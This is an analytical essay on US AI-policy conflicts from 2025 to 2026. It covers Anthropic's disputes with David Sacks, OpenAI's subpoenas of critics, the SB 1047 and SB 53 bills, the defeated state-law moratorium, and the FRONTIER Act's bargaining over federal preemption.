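Some of the winners have already disappointed their backers. Leading the Future spent $1.1 million on McAdams, who called for careful federal guardrails after his victory and warned that AI could "destroy our kids". His tone would worry an investor, although federal rules are compatible with the national framework that Leading the Future wants. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom the group supported with nearly $600,000, stayed closer to its position and stressed American competitiveness.

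Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, but he came out in favour of state regulation of AI. By then, Public First had also run advertisements for him, citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption. As governor, he will be able to sign the kind of state law that Leading the Future wants Congress to override.

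## Attacks on rivals' motives and legitimacy

Leading the Future's later advertisements against Alex Bores attacked his former employer rather than his AI law. The networks often attack each other in the same way. Officials who come to believe that a rival is greedy or secretly paid may stop listening to it, and then nobody has to answer its proposal.

A policy can be good even if some of its supporters have bad motives. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of food safety. Large restaurant chains can follow hygiene rules more cheaply than a family café, and they have better political connections. A chain might lobby for a strict rule partly to hurt small competitors, but customers would still gain if the rule prevented enough food poisoning. Competition can also survive such rules, since San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants.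 Motives matter more when officials have to take a company's word for something, such as the results of its internal tests.

### Sacks's case against Anthropic

David Sacks questioned Anthropic's motives on a podcast in May 2025. He said that mass job losses and loss of control over AI were legitimate worries, but that the company exaggerated them and had "an agenda", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). That October, as the White House adviser on AI, he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups, Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, found the attack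 "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

Dario Amodei replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

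The exemption addresses only part of the charge, because Sacks's argument about fixed costs is strongest for medium-sized competitors, which are not exempt. If an outside audit cost $10 million a year, it would take about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026. A competitor just above the $500 million limit would spend 2%, about 130 times Anthropic's share. A start-up with $50 million in revenue would spend 20% if it were not exempt. According to Lawfare, though, start-ups dispute that the exemption protects them.

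By August 2026 the quarrel had moved to federal testing. Demis Hassabis had proposed a body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, and Amodei supported the idea. After the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, Amodei replied on X that the company tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and help their challengers. For example, models behind the frontier would face easier tests. Sacks was unconvinced and called any such regulator a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and modify. Exempting such models weakens the charge of regulatory capture but leaves some of the risk unregulated.

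In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had given members of Congress a draft bill, which is better evidence of what the company wants. The table draws on Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The limit on which companies the bill covers comes from the policy framework behind the draft.

| Provision | Who probably gains most |
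|---|---|
| Covers only developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Smaller competitors |
| Outside evaluators review developers, who may pay them, and report imminent dangers within 72 hours | The public, if the evaluators are independent |
| The government can block a model only if it poses a near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | Large developers |
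| Only the Commerce Department can seek a block, and a federal judge decides | Large developers |
| Federal law overrides some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Large developers |

These terms spare most start-ups, so they do not fit Sacks's charge well. They do fit the accusation in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic wanted to protect itself from the government. Mowshowitz, who wants stricter rules than Sacks does, later pointed out that even the July attack on Hugging Face would have fallen below the draft's threshold for harm. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the draft also ignored harms such as AI-powered fraud.

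Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act in some ways. He also offered an innocent explanation for its weak emergency powers, that a president who disliked a particular company could abuse stronger ones. Anthropic had reason to fear this, since the administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Self-interest and a reasonable fear of abuse would each lead a company to write this clause, so the clause is weak evidence for either motive.

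Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said the company had taken the threshold from California law and would revise the clause on state laws, in a reply quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. By the end of November, Amodei was publicly opposing broad preemption, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Sacks responded by asking whether Amodei knew what his own lobbyists had been pushing for.

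In the September post that Townhall reproduced, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. Sacks still called the proposals Amodei published that day obvious regulatory capture. The delay was short and Anthropic was still asking for legislation, but it had begun to do what Sacks asked.

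There would be stronger evidence of capture if Anthropic supported a rule that burdened smaller or open-weight competitors without reducing a comparable danger. Continued support for a rule that made it lose customers or its lead would count against the charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial racing is dangerous and wants regulation, but asks why the company that is winning the race should help decide its speed. His argument for having someone else write the rules holds even if Amodei is sincere.

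### Billionaires and the "TESCREAL" critique

Critics on the right and left describe the safety network as a small ideological group with a few rich patrons. A Townhall column argues this from the right, citing Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after at most four months there and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew 165 million views. The first three accounts to promote the post belonged to people who run groups that have received money from Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Coxon had once held a scholarship from Dustin Moskovitz's foundation. Tallinn and Moskovitz have both invested in Anthropic. The columnist concludes that Anthropic's owners are paying for the movement that wants to regulate the company.

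The column is right that the safety network's funding is concentrated, with Moskovitz and Tuna as its main source, but it overstates its case. It describes more than $1 billion of Moskovitz's spending as advocacy, although most of his money pays for research and training. It also notes that 76% of sampled accounts that shared Coxon's post were foreign, which is unremarkable because most of the platform's users are outside the United States. An investor in Anthropic would profit from regulation of the company only if the rules hurt its competitors more, so the accusation depends on Sacks's charge being true.

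The best-known attack of this kind from the left is *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements variously hope to enhance human beings with technology, create superhuman intelligence or secure a vast future population. Gebru and Torres trace them to twentieth-century eugenics, partly through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. They argue that the same ideals now drive the race to build artificial general intelligence. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and would prefer that developers build systems for defined tasks.

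Defenders reply that the acronym TESCREAL lumps together people with very different politics. In 2023, the sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh compared the critique to a conspiracy theory. The history that Gebru and Torres describe may explain why some people find a vast technological future attractive, but it cannot show whether a particular model could help someone make a virus. Their bundle includes people who want to build superintelligence quickly and people who want to stop it, so membership is a poor guide to the policies a person supports. The objection about testing is much stronger and does not depend on the history of eugenics.

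The charge of ideological control would be more convincing if funders regularly dropped researchers who reached unwelcome conclusions. It is weakened to some extent because people with no ties to those funders have come to support the same rules. Before the midterms, the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill to let the government block unsafe models, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026).

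### Hidden sponsors and OpenAI's subpoenas

Critics accuse the light-touch network of disguising corporate lobbying as a public cause. They point to its super PACs' advertisements and hard-to-trace payments in the midterms. One of these super PACs, Leading the Future, can answer that its rival, Public First, has undisclosed donors too. Leading the Future also presents itself as a counterweight to a powerful campaign against AI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

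A campaign is a front if companies control it while it claims to speak for others. The best evidence would be who chooses its positions and whether it would survive without corporate donors. Leading the Future's known funding comes overwhelmingly from investors and executives, which shows whose interests it represents. Small firms may still be right that laws that differ from state to state are expensive to follow.

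In 2025 OpenAI suspected its critics of being fronts for Elon Musk, who was suing it over its plan to restructure. It used the lawsuit to subpoena at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). In August a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group with three full-time employees that was working on SB 53, California's AI safety bill. Calvin said OpenAI demanded all his private communications about the bill, as Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another watchdog, said OpenAI in effect wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. He said that if the company had simply asked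 whether Musk funded him, he would have told it no.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether its commercial rivals were working with Encode. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and, in Kwon's view, had not fully disclosed its funding. Kwon called subpoenas a standard way to gather information in a lawsuit. He also said that delivery by a sheriff was routine and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. But OpenAI had asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed certain federal or international agreements, which Calvin thought could exempt most large developers.

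OpenAI had some reason to ask whether Musk funded Encode. According to an article on MEXC, Encode denied taking money from him but had received some from the Future of Life Institute, which he advises. A company with "Tesla" in its name also seemed to point to Musk, but it belonged to an elderly couple who had named it after their street. But OpenAI did not need Calvin's messages about a state bill to find out who funded Encode. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", while acknowledging that he might be risking his career.

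Encode refused to hand over any documents, and by October Calvin had heard nothing more. The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which became law in September. But Johnston said insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of the news coverage, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. Months later, the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reported that the subpoenas still unsettled non-profit leaders. Internal messages could show whether OpenAI meant to intimidate its critics. Without them, the breadth of the requests is the best evidence that OpenAI wanted more than Musk's financial records.

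### China as a reason to avoid rules

Critics of the light-touch network say that it invokes China to avoid rules it would oppose anyway. Sacks said of federal testing, "China's gonna win if we do this." He argued that American developers would wait in long queues while China refused to adopt the same constraints.

Kahn replies that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, and that America won the Cold War while closely regulating nuclear material. These comparisons show that a country can regulate without losing its lead, but they do not fully answer Sacks's objection, because a labelling rule does not delay the training or release of a model. How much of its lead the United States would lose by requiring a test depends mainly on how long the test takes. Sacks compares the proposed body to aviation and drug regulators that take years. A delay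 that long would use up a lead measured in months, but a two-week test covering only a few models would not.

The safety side also invokes China when doing so helps its case. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In 2025 he dismissed the claim that state laws would give China the lead, and said the real danger was American chips in Chinese data centres.

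A reasonable test of sincerity is whether people accept measures against China that hurt their own interests. Anthropic says it gave up significant revenue by refusing to serve Chinese-controlled companies. A chip maker that warns about China while lobbying to sell it processors fails this test. Passing the test makes a speaker more credible, but it doesn't show how much delay the country can tolerate.

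### Ngo's argument about power

In 2024 Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, explained why the safety network attracts so much suspicion. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), he argued as follows:

1. The safety network is structurally power-seeking, meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, favours people who share its worries for jobs and grants, and recruits students. Ngo thinks it does this more than most advocacy groups because it is unusually focused on results, feels great urgency and concentrates on elites.
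2. The wider world defends itself against anyone who seems to be gathering power. Outsiders cannot easily check motives, so they judge a proposal partly by who would gain power from it. Ngo cites hostile journalism, criticism of billionaire funding and the growth of an accelerationist movement around open-source AI.
3. The struggle will intensify as AI matters more, because people who are extremely good at winning power will join it. Strategies that depend on gaining power will then become harder to carry out.

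Ngo did not accuse anyone of selfishness, and he accepted that nobody achieves anything without some power. He recommended more work on legitimacy, such as informing the public and preventing any group, including the safety network, from gaining too much control. He also recommended valuing competence over agreement with the network's beliefs, because a capable official who does not yet worry about AI may respond well once the danger is obvious. He warned people against thinking that their job is to "ensure" a good outcome, because those who think this way try to control others, provoke resistance, become more worried and then seek still more control.

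Critics replied that AI companies, including Ngo's own employer, seek far more power than any campaign group and would benefit if the safety network held back. Ngo answered that the public already expects companies to behave this way. This explains why he wrote about the network, but companies could still gain whatever influence it gives up. Others feared that advocates who avoid seeking power would end up asking only for what companies already accept. One suggested that the network get better at winning instead. Critics also doubted Ngo's claim that the network seeks more power than large environmental groups do, for which he offered reasons but no measurements.

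A later reviewer of the same post objected that Ngo had greatly underestimated polarisation. The reviewer argued that Americans' party loyalties now match their other social divisions so closely that almost any prominent issue becomes partisan unless the electoral system changes. Safety advocates need public attention to pass a law, but that attention can cost them support from one of the parties, and on this view being more civil would hardly prevent it.

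### How the argument has held up

Ngo was right that the struggle would intensify. Since 2024, AI super PACs have spent tens of millions of dollars on elections, OpenAI has subpoenaed its critics, and the government has forced a company to withdraw its best models.

His explanation of the backlash is harder to confirm. He believes that safety advocates' attacks on open-source AI helped turn scattered online opponents into a political force, and that SB 1047 led principled libertarians to join them. But investors with billions at stake had reasons to oppose binding rules whoever proposed them. New York's RAISE Act applied only to the largest developers, yet Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against its sponsor, Bores. A moderate proposal may still win over undecided legislators.

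By late 2026, AI companies also faced resistance. Curi (2026) wrote in *Washington's message to AI execs* that AI leaders had become a "monumental political liability". This fits Ngo's claim that societies resist people who seem to be gathering power, but the safety network could also gain from the same reaction. Anthropic faces both kinds of suspicion, since Sacks accuses it of seeking too much regulation and Representative Greg Casar wants an outright ban on superintelligence instead of the slowdown its CEO has called for, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

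The Trump administration's change of course supports his advice about competence. In July 2025 the president warned against stopping AI with "foolish rules", yet by May 2026 his officials were preparing government reviews of new models. In *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, Alberto attributes the change mainly to the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but also to Sacks's departure as AI adviser and worries among voters in both parties. Officials who had shown little sympathy for the safety network thus moved towards one of its main demands once the danger looked concrete, though only partway, because Trump insisted that the reviews be voluntary.

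The evidence on polarisation is mixed. After the Democrats won the midterms, Sacks predicted that they would use model approvals to build a "surveillance and censorship state", a prediction that gives Republicans a partisan reason to oppose testing. But Thune and Cruz had been negotiating a bill with similar powers, and in July the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran had introduced a bill that would let the homeland security secretary suspend AI products. The Business Times reported that the Democratic victories and growing public concern had made safety legislation more likely. So far, attention seems to have helped the safety network more than hurt it. The first votes in the new Congress will be a better test, because Republicans will have to decide whether to support safety bills that Democrats can claim as their own.

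## Alliances of opponents on particular laws

Networks that attack each other's motives sometimes want the same law to pass or fail. Constitutional lawyers call this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people accept a particular rule or decision without agreeing on why it is right. For example, a conservative who distrusts Washington and a union leader who distrusts employers can both want states to keep their AI laws. An alliance of "Baptists and bootleggers" is similar, except that one partner is motivated by money.

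### Agreeing on a rule but not on the reasons

In 2021 the policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that people worried about AI's near-term harms and those worried about its long-term dangers make agreements of this kind. They thought such agreements suited cases where nobody could settle the underlying dispute soon and a shared practical problem was urgent. They believed AI policy met both conditions, though they acknowledged that others might consider it less urgent.

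They argued mainly that officials listen more to a united group, and they supported this with cases from other technologies. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences agreed on concrete policies and built links with both American officials and Soviet scientists. Their work helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in 2003 and left people with a caricature of their field. A few chosen cases cannot show that unity caused these outcomes, and the treaty also suited two governments that wanted to limit an expensive arms race.

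Stix and Maas suggested four subjects for agreement: military AI, disinformation, the manipulation of citizens, and norms for publishing risky research. Researchers who fear that criminals will misuse today's language models can support reviewing risky research before publication, and so can those who fear what far more capable successors might do.

Stix and Maas also saw drawbacks. Partners who never discuss their reasons may not know how far their agreement extends, so it can collapse when circumstances change. It can also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. The partners may even settle on a principle such as "responsible development", which is too vague to require anything. To avoid this, Stix and Maas advised tying each agreement to a specific policy.

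That advice makes agreement harder, because people's reasons for wanting a policy affect which details they will accept. Safety and ethics advocates can both ask for outside audits of AI models. But when they draft a bill, they have to decide whether auditors will check models for bias or for whether they help people make biological weapons, who will pay the auditors, and what will happen to a company that fails. They may then argue over the bill's wording because of the disagreement they had set aside.

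### SB 1047 and SB 53

In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California, a bill covering AI models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Its sponsors were the campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety, which wanted to prevent catastrophes; Encode, then a youth organisation; and the California arm of the Economic Security Project, which campaigns against concentrated economic power. The bill also planned a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, which gave the Economic Security Project its own reason to join. Other supporters included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Elon Musk.

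Its opponents were just as varied, and included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Most objections concerned the bill's liability rules, which let the attorney general sue a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, and its effect on open-weight models. Li argued that a developer could not control what strangers did with modified copies, and that requiring developers to be able to shut models down would discourage companies from publishing them.

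Wiener made concessions in August 2024, many of them at Anthropic's request. He dropped a proposed new agency, removed the threat of perjury charges and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Earlier amendments had restricted the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the other large companies stayed opposed. Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone used a model in a risky setting.

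Li, one of the best-known critics of the original bill, then helped lead the working group that Newsom convened. Wiener based much of the replacement bill, SB 53, on the group's report. Encode and the Economic Security Project's California arm returned as sponsors, and Anthropic fully supported the new bill.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required, and developers must publish a redacted copy | Required, and large developers must publish it |
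| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly, from 2026 | None |
| Legal exposure | Lawsuits over catastrophic harm | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

To get a law passed, SB 53's supporters gave up the bill's strongest powers. Without the shutdown duty and liability for harm, developers of open-weight models had little left to fear, and the academic opposition faded. But the concessions weakened the law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that xAI complies by publishing only a cursory account of how it manages risk, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. In September 2026, Newsom signed two further bills that set out a framework for independent audits of AI systems, restoring part of what SB 53's supporters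 had given up.

By 2025 several companies already had their own safety frameworks, and Newsom could rely on his experts' report, so the comparison does not prove that narrowing a bill is enough to pass it.

### The defeat of the 2025 moratorium

In Congress, the light-touch network wanted a new law, and its opponents only had to block it. House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into their 2025 budget bill. A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to end debate, but the Senate's Byrd Rule requires every provision in a budget bill to have a real effect on federal spending or revenue.

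Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, therefore tied the ban to broadband grants. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) explains that this backfired. Advocacy groups warned that a state that regulated AI could lose its share of the whole $42 billion broadband programme, not just of the $500 million in new money. This gave even states that cared little about AI a reason to object.

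The opposition came to include 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Their reasons varied widely:

- Arkansas's Republican governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, defended the right of states to regulate. WPLN, a Nashville radio station, reports that parents whose children had died after online harms also appealed to Congress, and that AI safety advocates called the ban a gift to an industry avoiding accountability.
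- The Teamsters union's president, Sean O'Brien, called it "a disaster for communities and working people", in a statement that the Dallas Express quotes.
- Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, two influential conservative populists, saw a giveaway to technology giants, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025).
- Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, thought the ban would end useful experiments in the states, as Reason reports.

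Dario Amodei of Anthropic had also called the moratorium too blunt. His opposition to it caused the alliance no difficulty, because members did not have to appear publicly with him or accept any text he drafted.

Cruz made concessions, first limiting the threat to the new $500 million and then negotiating with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, over a five-year ban with exceptions, according to StateScoop. Blackburn wanted to protect children and her state's musicians, whom Tennessee's ELVIS Act shields from AI imitations of their voices. The compromise exempted such laws, but only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics called this phrase vague and expected many lawsuits over it, according to Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025), so the laws Blackburn wanted to save might not have survived in court.

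Advocates pressed this point, and Blackburn withdrew within about a day. She joined Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey in an amendment to delete the ban. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July 2025, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed, according to the Senate Press Gallery's log (2025).

That margin exaggerates how unpopular preemption was. Cruz himself voted to delete the ban because it had no chance once the compromise failed. He said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it, and that President Trump had called it terrific, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Cruz had an interest in saying so, but Davis, who was on the winning side, also believed the companies had been about to win the previous morning. The alliance probably won because Blackburn changed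 her mind over a few words, and most senators then avoided a pointless vote for an unpopular cause.

The moratorium's supporters tried again that November, through the annual defence bill. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the largest technology companies, called the attempt "zombie" preemption (*ALERT*, 2025), and the earlier opponents regrouped. Members of Congress objected in a letter to the leaders of both parties on 26 November (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). Congress left the ban out of the bill, and Trump issued his executive order against state AI laws in December.

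The order also called for a federal law that would leave states' child-safety rules alone. Such an exemption could draw child-safety campaigners away from the opposition, whether or not the White House intended this. But in February 2026 the administration told Utah's Senate leader that a bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia was "unfixable", although the bill would have required some chatbot companies to publish plans for protecting children. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

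### The case for one standard and the case for state laws

Supporters of a single national standard argue that a developer trains a model once and offers it in every state, so it will often apply the strictest state's rule everywhere. California's legislature, elected by a state with about 12% of the country's people, can then in effect set policy for the other 88%, who never voted for it. Cruz's committee warned in talking points, quoted by Reason, that states would end up "strangling AI deployment with EU-style regulation".

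Differences between state laws add to the cost. Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA told a panel on 1 December 2026 that states might define AI products differently, leaving businesses unsure which rules applied to them. He thought small businesses would suffer most and some services would leave states where compliance was too hard, as Keith reported. Schruers said he wanted a harmonised national approach, not preemption for its own sake. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who leads the effort in the House, promises developers "clear rules of the road" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

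Charlie Bullock, who works on catastrophic risk and opposes broad preemption, makes perhaps the best argument for federal rules. Federal agencies have far more money and expertise than state ones and decades of practice writing technical regulations. Illinois has passed a law that will require audits of frontier developers, but it gives no agency clear power to define a proper audit. The companies will choose and pay their auditors, so auditors may compete for their business by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, ban conflicts of interest and revoke the licences of auditors who approved everything.

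Opponents of preemption reply that Congress has not passed such a law and may not do so for years. The 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules and put almost nothing in their place. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can copy. The 2026 draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is good evidence for this, because parts of it come almost word for word from SB 53. Fiefia also told the same panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI," and opponents argue that the technology changes too fast for states to wait.

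They also fear that a broad clause would remove laws that its drafters did not intend it to cover. Bullock cites California's ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs. The Supreme Court struck it down because federal law reserved the regulation of slaughterhouses to the federal government, and the sales ban amounted to regulating them. A court could treat a state law about how chatbots talk to children the same way. If a company can obey that law only by retraining its model, the law in effect regulates training.

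Each side is strongest on a different question. The argument about expertise supports passing a federal law but not removing state laws, because a federal agency could license auditors while California kept SB 53. Direct contradictions between state and federal law are also a weak reason for new preemption, since courts already set aside a state rule if a company cannot obey both. Alan Butler of EPIC makes this point and adds that Congress could reduce the differences among laws by matching the strongest state protections.

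The remaining cost comes from complying with many rules that differ without contradicting each other. This cost is still modest for frontier developers, because the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois are nearly identical. It may be much higher for an ordinary business that uses AI in many states and has to keep up with over a hundred new state laws a year. Yet the bills that have come closest to a bargain in Congress mostly concern frontier developers.

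### Bargaining over a federal law

Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan agreed to work with him after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unprecedented hacking abilities. On 4 June 2026 they published the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, accepted compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits. Trahan, who had opposed it, accepted a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

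Her former allies had objected before they saw the text. On 21 May, 47 organisations urged her to reject any deal that would preempt state AI laws, in a letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2026). They included Encode and the Future of Life Institute from the safety network, along with Public Citizen, the American Federation of Teachers, Greenpeace, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and a society of film and television composers. On 16 June, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

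Trahan answered that federal law would govern how companies build models and that states could still govern how people use them. Bullock doubted that courts would separate the two so clearly, because the draft counted fine-tuning and safety decisions before release as development. He expected the clause to override, among other laws, parts of a Texas law against building systems to produce child sexual abuse material. He thought most safety advocates would accept or at least not oppose a "one-to-one" exchange, in which federal rules on catastrophic risk replaced only the state rules on the same subject. But he argued that it made little political sense to override child-safety laws without offering their supporters anything in the bill.

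Seven weeks later, Trahan and Obernolte proposed something close to that exchange in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Under the bill, the largest developers would permanently keep a licensed outside evaluator. An evaluator who found an imminent danger of catastrophe would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model for 90 days at a time (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

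| Proposal | State laws it would override | Duration | Federal rules in exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws aimed at AI | Ten years, later five | Almost none |
| Discussion draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" model development | Three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting | No end date | The same, with emergency power to suspend a model |
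| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only those weaker than the federal rules | Full text not released | Wider incident reporting, and audits of AI that helps build new models |

The narrower clause divided the alliance. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had signed the May letter against any preemption, called the bill "very much a step in the right direction", though he said important issues remained. Bullock called it the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere. Even Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological development, liked its "light-touch" focus on a handful of companies. These comments appear in *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Trahan's office. The digital rights group Public Knowledge later supported the bill too, according to a statement on Capitol Releases, a site that archives congressional press releases.

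Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the safeguards group that Brad Carson leads, was less satisfied. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objected that state laws would lose force immediately, while the market for licensed evaluators would take years to develop. He also noted that the new bill's restrictions on states, though narrower, would be permanent. Those in the June draft would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

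Trahan's "floor preemption" of 19 November would meet most of these objections, but it would remove much of what Obernolte bargained for. Companies would still have to follow any stricter state laws, so the country would have a minimum standard instead of a uniform one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not accepted the changes by 1 December and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

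Under a federal floor, someone would also have to decide which law is stricter, as Broadband Breakfast notes. Suppose federal law required 10 companies to report incidents within three days, and a state required 50 companies to report within 15 days. The federal deadline is shorter, but the state rule covers more companies. Courts would have to decide how to compare the two unless Congress specified it.

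### OpenAI and Common Sense Media

In the third contest, OpenAI joined one of its critics, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families. In 2025 the group sponsored a California bill to keep children away from companion chatbots that could encourage self-harm or sexual conversation. Newsom vetoed it that October because he thought it might amount to a ban on minors using such products. Jim Steyer, the group's founder, responded in November with a ballot initiative, which would let voters pass the law without the governor's approval. OpenAI then filed a rival initiative.

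OpenAI and Common Sense Media both had reasons to avoid competing ballot measures in California. Competing campaigns are expensive and may confuse voters into rejecting both measures. If voters approve two conflicting measures in the state, the one with more votes prevails, so either side's measure could have won a majority without taking effect. In January 2026 the two announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would require age checks, parental controls and independent audits. Common Sense Media could expect to run a well-funded campaign with OpenAI rather than against it. OpenAI gained a say in the wording and an ally whom parents trusted.

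Several child-safety groups that had made no such bargain signed an open letter claiming that the measure would shield AI companies from liability and weaken age verification. Their concern about liability was especially serious because California's legislature normally cannot amend a law passed by voters unless the law itself allows it, which makes mistakes much harder to correct than in an ordinary bill.

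Common Sense Media met the opposing groups in February. The partners then put the measure on hold and turned to the legislature. They set up a political committee, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, to support the effort. OpenAI pledged $10 million and was still its only funder in April. In March the coalition asked child-safety groups to endorse a list of priorities broad enough that few people would object to them. Some of the groups said they had not known how deeply OpenAI was involved, and at least two withdrew when they found out.

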